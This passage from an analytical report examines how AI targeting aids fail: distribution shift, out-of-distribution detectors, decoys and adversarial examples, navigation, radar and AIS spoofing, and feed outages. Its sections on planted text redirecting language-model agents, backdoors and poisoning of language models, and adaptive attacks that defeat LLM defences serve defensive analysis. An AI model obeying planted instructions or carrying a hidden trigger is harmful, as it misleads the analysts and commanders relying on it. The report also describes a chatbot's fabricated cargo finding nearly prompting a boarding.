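The obvious remedy is to train systems on the conditions that degrade recognition. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), summarising earlier studies, reports that training on bad-weather images generally works better than cleaning up the image before detection. Yet most camera systems for spotting drones are still developed and evaluated in clear air, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026).

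Adding variety to the training images does not help if it leaves fewer of the most useful ones. With the total number of images fixed, Shaya's models trained at two or three angles did no better on a new angle than those trained at one, provided the nearest training angle was equally far away. In a test at 45 degrees, models trained only at 30 degrees scored 71 percent, while those trained on the same number of images split between 15 and 30 degrees scored 64 percent. More images at every angle might have helped, but he did not test that.

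Incomplete coverage can even reduce accuracy. Shaya trained a model on all 40 vehicle types at 15 degrees and on 30 of them at 60 degrees as well. At 60 degrees, accuracy on the ten missing types was 9 percent, compared with 22 percent when no type had training images at that angle. The model labelled about 90 percent of the pictures of missing types as one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle. An army could easily create this problem, because it can photograph its own lorries from every side but may have only a few oblique pictures of a new enemy launcher. The model would then tend to mistake the launcher for a familiar vehicle when seeing it from above.

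Computer-generated images, known as synthetic data, could fill such gaps. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, a study from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained models on simulated radar images of ten vehicles and tested them on real images. At first the models identified only 11 to 26 percent of the real images correctly. Adding heavy random noise to the simulated images during training raised this to between 73 and 92 percent, probably by making the models less sensitive to the simulated images' unrealistically clean backgrounds.

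That is a large gain, but the researchers chose the noise level by checking it against these same real images, so simulation reduced the need for real pictures of the targets without removing it. Fifty models that differed only in their random starting values also scored anywhere from 10 to 96 percent on real images taken at a new angle of about 30 degrees. This test had only 114 images of two vehicles, so the extremes may exaggerate the spread, but a buyer who tests one model could be badly misled about another trained the same way.

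Retraining on simulated darkness helped less. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors with moderately darkened pictures, and recall at the darkest setting rose from zero to between 6 and 19 percent. On the real night photographs, the one retrained detector they tried found 4 of 759 people instead of 2. In other conditions, retraining improved one detector slightly on average and made the other two worse, so a detector retrained for darkness must be tested again in smoke, dust and rain.

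### Adding another kind of sensor

A second kind of sensor helps if it does not fail in the same conditions as the first. For example, thermal infrared works without daylight, and radar can be used when the air is not clear. *A Task-Driven Evaluation* cites work in which combining sensor types improved detection in weather that was absent from the training data.

Each sensor has its own weaknesses. A commander who switches from a camera to radar avoids the problem of smoke but then relies on a model that has trouble with unfamiliar angles. If smoke blocks the camera and the radar model detects a launcher from an unfamiliar angle, the fusion software has only one source, and that source is doubtful. Using both sensors also requires collecting training data for each.

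### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also add software that flags out-of-distribution inputs and sends them to an analyst. Rainey and colleagues tested a common design, in which a trained network converts each picture into a list of numbers that serve as coordinates. The detector measures the distance from a new picture to the nearest training picture and flags the new picture if that distance exceeds a limit. The researchers set the limit so that about 1 percent of ordinary training pictures would exceed it.

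An analyst mainly wants to know when the label is wrong, and the flags did not reliably show this. The table gives counts, calculated from the published percentages, for models A and D. These had the lowest and highest accuracy, respectively, on the real images used to choose the noise level.

| Test pictures | Model | Wrong labels flagged | Wrong labels missed | Correct labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
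| 1,345 real, familiar angle | A | 194 | 223 | 212 |
| 1,345 real, familiar angle | D | 96 | 76 | 336 |
| 114 real, steeper angle | A | 75 | 9 | 25 |
| 114 real, steeper angle | D | 22 | 0 | 87 |
| 1,345 simulated, without added noise | A | 16 | 5 | 875 |
| 1,345 simulated, without added noise | D | 83 | 5 | 1,135 |

On real pictures from a familiar angle, model A's detector missed more than half of the wrong labels and raised 212 false warnings. At the steeper angle, the detector flagged nearly everything for both models, although A was usually wrong and D usually right. The flags did carry some information at the familiar angle, where A was right on 52 percent of flagged pictures and 76 percent of unflagged ones. An analyst could use the flags to decide which pictures to check first, but would still need to check the unflagged ones.

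Moving this limit trades missed warnings against false ones, as with a classifier's score threshold. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, measured this trade-off with aerial photographs of places such as beaches. They trained a model on one collection and used another as the unfamiliar data. Six detectors that judge one picture at a time had false-positive rates of 83 to 88 percent at a true-positive rate of 95 percent.

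Researchers use that measure in two ways. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts familiar pictures as the positive case, so its figures mean that a detector that accepts 95 of 100 familiar pictures also lets through 83 to 88 of 100 unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar pictures are the positive case, the same figures mean that a detector that catches 95 of 100 unfamiliar pictures also gives false warnings on 83 to 88 of 100 familiar ones. A targeting cell would miss most of the warnings it needed in the first case and have to check nearly every picture by hand in the second.

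Almansour and Tonguz got better results from methods that compare a batch of 16 to 64 pictures with the training data. These methods can reveal that a whole video feed has changed, such as when a dust storm arrives. But the software has to wait for the batch to fill, and one strange vehicle among 64 ordinary pictures would hardly affect the comparison. Almansour and Tonguz measured the computing times on a machine with 62 gigabytes of system memory and a separate graphics card, which is more than a small drone is likely to carry.

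The detectors themselves also perform poorly when conditions change. In *OpenEarthSensing* (2025), a large test on satellite and aerial images, their average performance fell by about 20 to 30 percent when the images were sampled differently and by 30 to 40 percent when the type of sensor changed. They often flagged familiar kinds of object as unfamiliar. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026), attempts to detect a ship classifier's errors on radar images from a different collection scored between 35 and 79 on a scale where 50 is random guessing, so some did worse than chance.

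Some conditions can be checked without a learned detector. An aircraft's instruments already record the angle of each radar image, and Shaya proposes sending an image to an analyst whenever that angle is far from the nearest training angle for any vehicle type under consideration. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest a similar check with a light meter. Neither study tested its proposal in operation, but both checks are simple and do not depend on the model's output. They cover only conditions that someone has thought to list and an instrument can measure, so they would not flag the unfamiliar water tanker at noon.

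## How spoofing produces false detections and false tracks

An enemy spoofs a system by feeding it false signals, objects or records so that it draws a wrong conclusion. Operators usually notice jamming because it drowns out a signal, but after successful spoofing the instruments and output still look normal.

False information can enter a targeting system through the scene in front of the sensor, the radio signals the system receives, the records it reads, or the data used to train its model. The entry point matters because a check that exposes a wooden decoy launcher will not detect a forged cargo document.

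### Decoys, camouflage and altered shapes

A camera pointed at a wooden decoy launcher correctly records its shape and colour, and the recogniser draws a box around it and labels it "launcher" with a high score. More training pictures may not help, because from 3,000 metres the decoy and the real vehicle can look the same. A useful check is to measure something that wood does not reproduce, such as engine heat, radar echoes from metal, radio traffic or wheel tracks in the ground. Camouflage causes the opposite error, where the recogniser misses a real launcher.

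Decoys reduce precision even if the model's error rates on ordinary objects stay the same. In the earlier example, 36 of the model's 76 flags were right, or 47 percent. If the enemy adds 40 good decoys and the model flags 36 of them, only 36 of 112 flags are right, or 32 percent.

The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukrainian forces had built wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher. A senior Ukrainian official said the copies had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks, though the official had an obvious interest in giving a high number. The case doesn't show whether software or people identified the copies as launchers, but it does show that a cheap object can pass through a whole targeting process.

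In a case aimed more directly at software, Russia laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models had trouble recognising an aircraft covered this way. A person would still see a bomber. Bruce Draper, who managed a Pentagon research programme on such deception, told FlightGlobal in 2020 that image models tend to rely on fine visual texture, so disrupting it can sometimes fool them.

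### Adversarial examples as a search problem

The tyres were presumably a guess about what would confuse a model. An attacker with access to the model, or to a similar one, can instead calculate what would confuse it. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model err, often in a way that would not fool a person. FlightGlobal quotes Will Roper, then the US Air Force's head of acquisition, describing a picture that everyone would recognise as an airliner but that leading algorithms labelled a pig.

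The calculation is a search for the change that most increases the model's error within a set limit:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)$$

$x$ is the original picture, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the change, and $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. The function $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is. The largest change allowed is $\epsilon$, which is commonly a limit on how much any pixel value may change. Training adjusts the parameters to make $L$ small, whereas this search keeps them fixed and adjusts the picture to make $L$ large.

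Tiny changes can be enough because there are so many pixels. Take a truck that covers 60 by 20 pixels, or 1,200 in all, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The raw score for "launcher" leads the score for "lorry" by 3. In a simplified model, changing one pixel from black to white shifts that lead by only 0.15. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.02, each in the harmful direction, shifts the lead by

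$$1{,}200 \times 0.02 \times 0.15 = 3.6$$

and the label becomes "lorry". Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and would typically shift the lead by about 0.1. So a model that tolerates a noisy sensor may still be easy to attack. Real networks do not respond in such a simple way, and the search usually proceeds in many small steps.

An attacker in the field can't adjust individual pixels in someone else's camera. Research on physical attacks therefore often limits how much area the attacker can alter, rather than how much each pixel can change. A printed patch can have any appearance but can cover only part of the object or the ground beside it.

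### Why an attack on one model may work on another

FlightGlobal distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has some access to the model and understands how it works, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only probe it from outside. Keeping the model's parameters secret gives the defender only limited protection, because an attacker can train a stand-in model on similar pictures, search for a change that fools the stand-in, and hope that it also fools the real model.

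This often works to some extent, because models trained on similar data tend to pick up similar patterns, including ones that people do not notice. If both models rely on the texture of launch tubes, disrupting that texture affects both. Transfer becomes less reliable as the models' training data, sensors and designs diverge, and probably more reliable when both sides start from the same public model. In 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked for ways to disrupt machine vision without access to the training set or the model's design.

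### What survives outside the laboratory

Attacks designed on a computer are usually weaker in the physical world. Printers do not reproduce colours exactly, and shade, distance, motion blur and viewing angle all alter the pattern before it reaches the model. The attacker can search for a pattern that works on average across many such variations, but it will usually be weaker in any one set of conditions than a pattern designed for them.

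In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier they were attacking misread the sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car. The drop in success rate was modest, but the researchers knew the model, and it only had to classify the sign.

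*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang et al., 2025) tested published attacks on commercial cars and found a much bigger gap. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but overall success was much lower than the academic results had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory, so hiding it for a few frames has little effect. A targeting aid that tracks a vehicle across frames might benefit in the same way, but memory can also preserve a false detection after the decoy or pattern has left the frame.

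*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a physical test on vehicles seen from above. The researchers placed printed patches on car roofs or on the ground around the cars, then filmed from about 40 metres up in a side street and from a drone about 60 metres above a car park. The cars were stationary or moving, in sun or shade. The researchers based their measure of success on the detector's objectness score, which indicates how strongly part of an image resembles an object of interest.

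A large drop in the score does not always hide the car. If a patch lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still reports the car. The drone in this experiment also flew at only 60 metres, while the launcher model's operating envelope begins at 2,000 metres. With the same lens, a patch 60 pixels wide from 60 metres would be less than 2 pixels wide from 2,000 metres. A military drone would carry a longer lens, which would restore some of that detail and some of the patch's effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence about small drones flying low than about large ones flying high.

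### False positions, echoes and ships

Navigation spoofing falsifies the location assigned to a sensor's picture without changing the picture itself. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are weak at ground level, so a nearby transmitter can override them with imitations. The receiver then reports a wrong position with no sign of a fault.

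If the drone that films the launcher reports a position 400 metres east of the true one, the targeting aid will also place the launcher about 400 metres too far east, because it calculates the launcher's coordinates from the drone's position and the camera's direction. Every other vehicle the drone detects will be misplaced by the same amount. The fusion software may then match the launcher to the database entry for some other building, even though the recogniser identified the launcher correctly. Comparing the reported position with data from the drone's inertial sensors, which track its movement without outside signals, can expose a sudden jump. A slow drift is harder to find because inertial sensors drift as well. Matching the video to a terrain map provides another check, and encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate than civilian ones.

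Some of the best counts of spoofing come from civil aviation. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and operators, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August, many of them near the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Most were airliners that happened to be passing by, so the count is weak evidence of how often spoofing misled a weapon or a targeting system.

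False echoes can make a radar detect objects that don't exist. A radar calculates distance from the time $t$ that a pulse takes to go out and return, $R = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. An imitation echo that arrives ten microseconds after the real one therefore appears to come from an object about 1,500 metres farther away. A single false echo might pass for noise, but a tracker joins echoes over time, and if successive false echoes move at a plausible speed, it produces a false track with a course and a speed. A second radar elsewhere can often reveal the false echoes, because an echo timed to look right from one place seldom looks right from another.

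Ship tracks are even easier to falsify. Most large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which was built to prevent collisions and does not verify what a ship reports. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. The US Naval Institute's USNI News reported that webcams, which do not depend on AIS, showed both ships still in port at Odesa. A fusion platform that accepted the AIS data without checking it would have shown two NATO warships near a Russian base.

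### Forged records and planted text

A fusion platform or a language-model agent also reads material that its own sensors did not record, including port documents, news reports, social media posts and intelligence databases. The more sources it uses, the more chances an enemy has to insert something false. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* makes this point about military decision-support systems in general, and lists synthetic imagery, forged documents and mass-produced disinformation among the means of deception that AI provides.

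Like a physical decoy, a forged picture of a launcher can produce a false detection. A forged document instead changes how the system interprets a real object. For example, a false delivery note could lead the system to identify the ordinary lorry in the video as a missile transport. An enemy could also use a false record to protect a real launcher, for example by listing its hiding place as a clinic.

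Planted text can also change what a language-model agent does. The model receives the agent's instructions and retrieved documents as one stream of text and does not reliably tell them apart. If a retrieved web page contains a sentence phrased as an order, the agent may follow it, perhaps by omitting a source from its summary or running a query that nobody requested. Software can limit the damage by restricting what an agent may do after reading outside material. It can also attach the supporting passage to every statement, so that an analyst can see where the claim came from.

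An enemy with access to the network may not need any of these tricks. If it can edit the target database, for example, it has no reason to design a patch for a roof. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) warns that ordinary cyber threats, such as insiders and software flaws, frequently outweigh the new attacks on AI.

Forgeries also make true records less useful, because a commander who has acted on a forged video may hesitate to act on a real one. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

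### The Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded

A month later, the CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described a false report written inside Bradley's command. The report circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, and stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

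ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells the CNN story in detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered the error.

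Nothing in this account indicates deception. CNN's sources blamed the chatbot, and one of them said such hallucinations, or invented statements, had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. A forged manifest could have led to the same false report, and outsiders can't rule one out because nobody has published what the analyst typed or what the chatbot retrieved. But the evidence suggests that the chatbot made the error without being deceived. Homeland Security Newswire cites the case as an example of the risk of combining sources, but the article is about attacks on data, so a hasty reader could easily mistake the case for an attack.

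The evidence is thin. It rests on four unnamed people, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence about the manifest originated, answered CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Retellings in several countries add no confirmation because they all depend on CNN. Some also make the account more definite. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the chatbot "made up a conclusion", whereas ynet says it incorrectly identified the material, which could also describe a misreading of a real document.

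The case is still relevant to spoofing because the same check applies to both problems. An official could have asked which document or intercept named the nuclear material. If none did, the claim was unsupported and the operation should have stopped. Otherwise, the official would have needed to ask where the source came from and whether independent evidence agreed with it. The report's polished format made officials less likely to ask these questions. According to experts cited in Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, the US government has no single set of standards for verifying what these tools produce.

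### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data that developers use to train, validate or test a model before the system enters service. In the simplest form, the attacker changes labels, for example by labelling pictures of launchers "lorry". The model then learns to classify launchers as lorries, and its recall for launchers falls. An independent test set should reveal this, unless the attacker has corrupted that set too.

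A backdoor is harder to find. The attacker adds training examples that teach the model to behave normally except when a particular trigger appears, such as a certain mark on a roof. The National Academies describe versions in which every training label remains correct, so checking the labels reveals nothing wrong. If none of 10,000 test pictures includes the mark, the model will score the same as a clean one. Testers also cannot try every possible mark, a task the National Academies call intractable.

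The attacker may need to poison very little training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models had learned from more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, which undermines the idea that a huge training set dilutes a few bad files. However, this backdoor only made the models produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, and it is unclear whether the same number of documents would be enough for a subtler effect, such as a wrong target label.

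An enemy can also corrupt training data without breaking into a computer. Armies collect that data by filming the enemy, who can stage what they film. If launchers travel disguised as bakery vans for a month, annotators may label them as vans, and the next version of the model will learn the error. The National Academies list camouflage, concealment and deception among the ways to corrupt training data, and note that retraining after deployment gives the enemy another opportunity. Armies naturally retrain on recent footage when conditions change, but that is the footage the enemy controls most.

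Developers can record where each file came from, keep a trusted set of older data, and compare a model's answers before and after each update. They can also install a monitor that watches for unusual behaviour while the model is in service. The National Academies suggest that testers plant a simulated backdoor and check whether the monitor detects the failures it causes.

### Training on attacks

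The most direct defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it the right answers. The search for the worst change then sits inside the usual search for good parameters:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over training pictures $x$ and their labels $y$. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues (2018) tried this on small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and limited the change in each colour value to 8 steps out of 255. The table gives the share of correct answers.

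| Training | Unaltered pictures | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training made the model much more accurate under attack, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by eight percentage points, and the model was still wrong more than half the time against the stronger attack. Later methods have improved on these figures, but the protection still applies mainly to the kind of change used in training. A model trained against faint changes to every pixel may have no protection against a conspicuous patch or a row of tyres.

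### Cross-checking and provenance

Independent sensors are a more promising defence for a targeting aid because no one has to predict the exact trick. Draper suggested in 2020 that a program could learn to classify objects from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, as well as from a camera. A decoy would then have to resemble the real object on all three sensors. An enemy can add a heater and metal reflectors, but each addition makes the decoy more expensive, until it is no longer worthwhile.

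How much a second report should raise confidence depends on whether it is independent of the first. Suppose 1 in 100 vehicles of a certain type carries missiles, and a report of missiles is ten times as likely when the vehicle carries them as when it does not. One report raises the probability from 1 percent to about 9 percent, and a second, independent report raises it to about 50 percent. If the second report merely copies the first, the probability should stay at about 9 percent, but software that treats the two as independent will still calculate about 50 percent. A forger who places the same false document on three websites exploits this error.

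Provenance checks trace a record back to its origin. A digital signature can show which device or organisation issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the content is true. A properly signed photograph may show a wooden decoy launcher, and a camera with a spoofed receiver will sign the wrong coordinates.

### Proofs that hold within a stated limit

For some models, mathematicians can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the label. In randomised smoothing, the software adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. If at least a share $p$ of all noisy copies would get that label, with $p$ above one half, the guaranteed radius is

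$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.84$, it is about 0.5. The software estimates $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee also carries a small stated chance of error.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports labels that were both correct and guaranteed within that radius for 49 percent of a large set of ordinary photographs. The guarantee covers every attack within the limit, including those not yet invented, but the limit is small. Changing each of the 1,200 colour values in a patch of 20 by 20 pixels by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, produces a total change of about 10.4, some twenty times the radius, so the proof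 doesn't apply to such a patch. No proof of this kind covers a decoy, because a decoy is a different object rather than a small change to a picture. Other methods give guarantees against patches up to a stated size, but they also reduce accuracy somewhat.

### Defences tested only against old attacks

Testers can show that a defence fails by finding one attack that works, but they cannot show that it holds by trying a list of known attacks, because an attack not on the list may do more damage. In the table on adversarial training, for example, a tester who knew only the one-step attack would have reported 56.1 percent accuracy for the defended model, but the stronger attack reduced it to 45.8 percent.

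The gap can be far wider if a defence makes it hard to calculate which change raises the error, because a standard attack then gets stuck even though harmful changes still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine recent defences and found this effect in seven. They designed attacks for each of the seven and broke six completely and one partly.

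The same thing has happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against planted instructions and against prompts that bypass a model's safety rules. The originally reported attack success rates were close to zero for most of the defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. An enemy who studies a targeting aid would adapt in the same way, so a credible test gives the attackers knowledge of the defence and time to work on it. Repairs are also slow. Machine-learning flaws often cannot be patched the way flaws in ordinary software can, according to Georgetown University research cited by *Air & Space Forces Magazine*.

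DARPA ran a programme on these problems called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which has since ended. Draper managed it in its early years. The programme aimed to establish theoretical foundations for robust models, but it did not produce a general defence. Its best-known results are evaluation tools: a virtual testbed called Armory, additions to a public toolbox of attacks and defences, and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places.

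Braunegg and colleagues (2020) reported in *APRICOT* that physical patches in the photographs could still make a detector report an object that was not there, sometimes even when the attacker had no access to the model. They found that sustaining the effect in uncontrolled surroundings was very difficult, and that software could flag the patches fairly well as anomalies. However, the patches were designed to fool object detectors, not to escape that software, so an attacker who knew about the flagging might do better.

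## What happens when data feeds are cut, delayed or out of date

An enemy may be able to block a targeting system's data feeds even if it cannot insert false information into them. A data feed is a continuing supply of information, such as video, radar tracks, positions or database updates. When a feed fails, the software usually keeps the last information it received. This information becomes stale, meaning that it was correct when recorded but may no longer be.

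### Five ways a feed can fail

Suppose a drone films the truck with the missile launcher at the edge of the wood at 10:00, and a commander looks at the screen at 10:04. In the meantime the feed may have failed in any of these ways:

- No data. The video stops at 10:00 and the screen goes black or shows an error.
- Late data. Video keeps arriving, but the picture on the screen at 10:04 shows the wood at 10:02. The truck drove off at 10:03 and still appears to be there.
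- Partial data. Some frames, sensors or areas are missing. The map may show no launchers in the eastern half of the district only because no drone is filming it.
- Frozen data. The picture stops changing while the display looks normal. A frozen picture of a parked truck looks the same as live video of one.
- An undelivered correction. An analyst established at 9:30 that the "launcher" is a water tanker and corrected one database, but the targeting aid reads a different copy.

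Unplugging a cable tests only for a cut feed, which is the easiest failure to notice because everyone can see a black screen. A correction that never arrives is probably the hardest to notice, because every link works and the video is live.

### Jamming, overload and lost service

A jammer can drown out a radio signal with relatively little power if it is closer to the receiver than the transmitter is, because received power falls with the square of the distance. A navigation satellite is about 20,000 kilometres from a drone. A jammer 20 kilometres away is a thousand times closer, so at equal transmitting power its signal arrives about a million times stronger. Directional antennas and better signal designs offset part of this advantage. A drone that loses satellite navigation can still send video but may be unable to determine where it was filmed, while one that loses its video link may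 have its exact position but be unable to send anything.

Jamming is routine in Ukraine. In *Meatgrinder*, a report for the British defence institute RUSI, Watling and Reynolds (2023) put Ukrainian drone losses at about 10,000 a month and discussed Russian electronic warfare as a major reason. The Washington Post reported in May 2024, from confidential Ukrainian assessments, that the share of satellite-guided Excalibur shells hitting their targets had fallen below 10 percent. Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, reports that Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software, says electronic warfare early in the conflict cut many drones' hit rates to 10 to 15 percent. The company was explaining its own products' poor performance, so it had a reason to stress the difficult conditions. These figures describe drones and munitions, and nobody has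 published a comparable count of errors by targeting aids, but they are good evidence that a targeting aid in such a war would often have to work without some of its inputs.

Satellite internet is harder to jam, and both armies came to rely on it. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) describes how SpaceX's Starlink service carried live video from Russian reconnaissance drones, and how soldiers used the video to correct artillery fire. In February 2026 Ukraine and SpaceX blocked all unregistered terminals, including the ones Russian forces had acquired. Ukrainian troops then retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, though the timing alone can't show how much the lost links contributed.

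Ukraine had the same problem that autumn. On the night of 14 October, drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connection when they flew faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. A soldier quoted in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026) said his unit first blamed the weather and only found in the morning that its other Starshield terminals had failed too. His unit warned others in time to save some drones, but elsewhere the army lost drones worth millions of dollars. The speed at which the connection failed was unclear at first. One corps reported losing the signal at 110 kilometres an hour, according to NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026), while UA.News' *Ukrainian Ministry of Defense is trying to determine reason for Starlink disruption* (2026) gives a range of 72 to 161 kilometres an hour, depending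 on the unit and equipment.

Ukraine's defence ministry announced on 24 October that the links again worked above 400 kilometres an hour, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). Ukrainian units have reported a new cap over Russian-held areas since 10 November, according to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*. Mint reports that SpaceX's chief, Elon Musk, ordered the October limits, but The Indian Express reports that he denied responsibility for those on Starshield.

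A stationary terminal would have passed any check during those ten days because the fault appeared only at speed. The video cut out when pilots flew fast, perhaps to evade fire or catch a moving target, so the footage that arrived overrepresented slow flight. Training or testing a model on that footage would carry over the same bias.

Networks can also fail from overload, even when every component works as designed. Suppose eight drones each send 10 megabits of video a second over a link that can carry 60. The backlog grows by 20 megabits a second, and after four minutes each new frame waits 80 seconds to get through. If the software discards frames to keep up, the data is incomplete instead of late. The US Navy ran into this limit in April 2025, when a report on drone-boat tests said that reliance on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", according to Futurism's *Pentagon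 Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*. That August, a worldwide Starlink outage cut off two dozen of the Navy's drone boats for almost an hour, according to Military Times' *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (2026).

Fusion platforms and language-model agents have further points of failure, because much of their computing may happen in a distant data centre. According to Homeland Security Newswire, enemies are likely to attack data centres and undersea cables for this reason. Losing one cable may not cut a system off at once, because the cable's traffic moves to other routes, but those routes can then become overloaded.

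Some gaps exist in peacetime because two systems have never exchanged records. They may use different formats, belong to different agencies or operate at different levels of secrecy. Staff then copy data across by hand, as they did between eight or nine systems before Maven, and each copy starts to go out of date as soon as it is made.

### Four minutes without a sighting

How quickly a sighting goes stale depends on what the target can do in the meantime. Suppose the truck can drive at up to 15 metres a second, or 54 kilometres an hour. With $v$ as its top speed and $\Delta t$ as the time since the last sighting, the truck must be inside a circle with

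$$R = v\,\Delta t, \qquad A = \pi R^2$$

where $R$ is the radius and $A$ the area.

| Time since last sighting | Radius | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.9 km | 2.5 km² |
| 2 minutes | 1.8 km | 10 km² |
| 4 minutes | 3.6 km | 41 km² |
| 8 minutes | 7.2 km | 163 km² |

Doubling the delay quadruples the area. The circle is an upper bound, because few trucks can drive through a wood at 54 kilometres an hour. If the truck can leave only by a single road, it is somewhere on a stretch of about 7 kilometres, which a drone can search much faster than 41 square kilometres.

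The delay also makes the truck harder to identify. Suppose the district has one similar truck for every two square kilometres. The circle then contains about one of them after one minute and about 20 after four. When the video returns and shows a truck inside the circle, the tracking software has to determine whether it is the one it was following. If the software wrongly joins a different truck to the old track, it labels that truck "launcher", and the commander gets a live picture and an accurate position for the wrong vehicle.

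### How the software fills the gap

Suppose the truck was driving north at 15 metres a second when the feed failed at 10:00. Programmers can choose among several responses, and the screen at 10:04 will look different for each.

| Response | What the screen shows at 10:04 | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a default | Speed zero, status "parked" | The default looks like a measurement |
| Hold the last value | The truck at the wood | The truck has left |
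| Extrapolate | The truck 3.6 km to the north | The truck has turned or stopped |
| Reweight the remaining sensors | A position from radar alone | The position is less precise than before |
| Stop | No position | A real threat disappears from the map |

The software can choose a response only if it detects the failure. It will normally detect that data has stopped. It can allow for late data if each frame includes its recording time; otherwise, it will treat a two-minute-old position as current. Partial data is harder to detect because a program may store the same blank whether a search found no launcher or no search took place. If a feed freezes or a correction never arrives, the software continues as usual.

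A frozen feed can cause a larger error than a lost one if the software doesn't notice the freeze. Suppose a camera locates a truck with a typical error of 10 metres and a radar locates it with a typical error of 50 metres. A standard method of combining them weights each source by $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is its typical error, so the camera gets 96 percent of the weight and the radar 4 percent. If the camera feed stops and the software notices, it relies on the radar alone and the typical error rises to 50 metres. If the camera feed freezes unnoticed and the truck drives 600 metres, the software still gives 96 percent of the weight to the old position, and the combined estimate is off by about 577 metres, even though the radar's typical error is still 50 metres. Real trackers often reject a reading that disagrees strongly with the others, but with only two sources they may reject the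 radar instead of the frozen camera feed.

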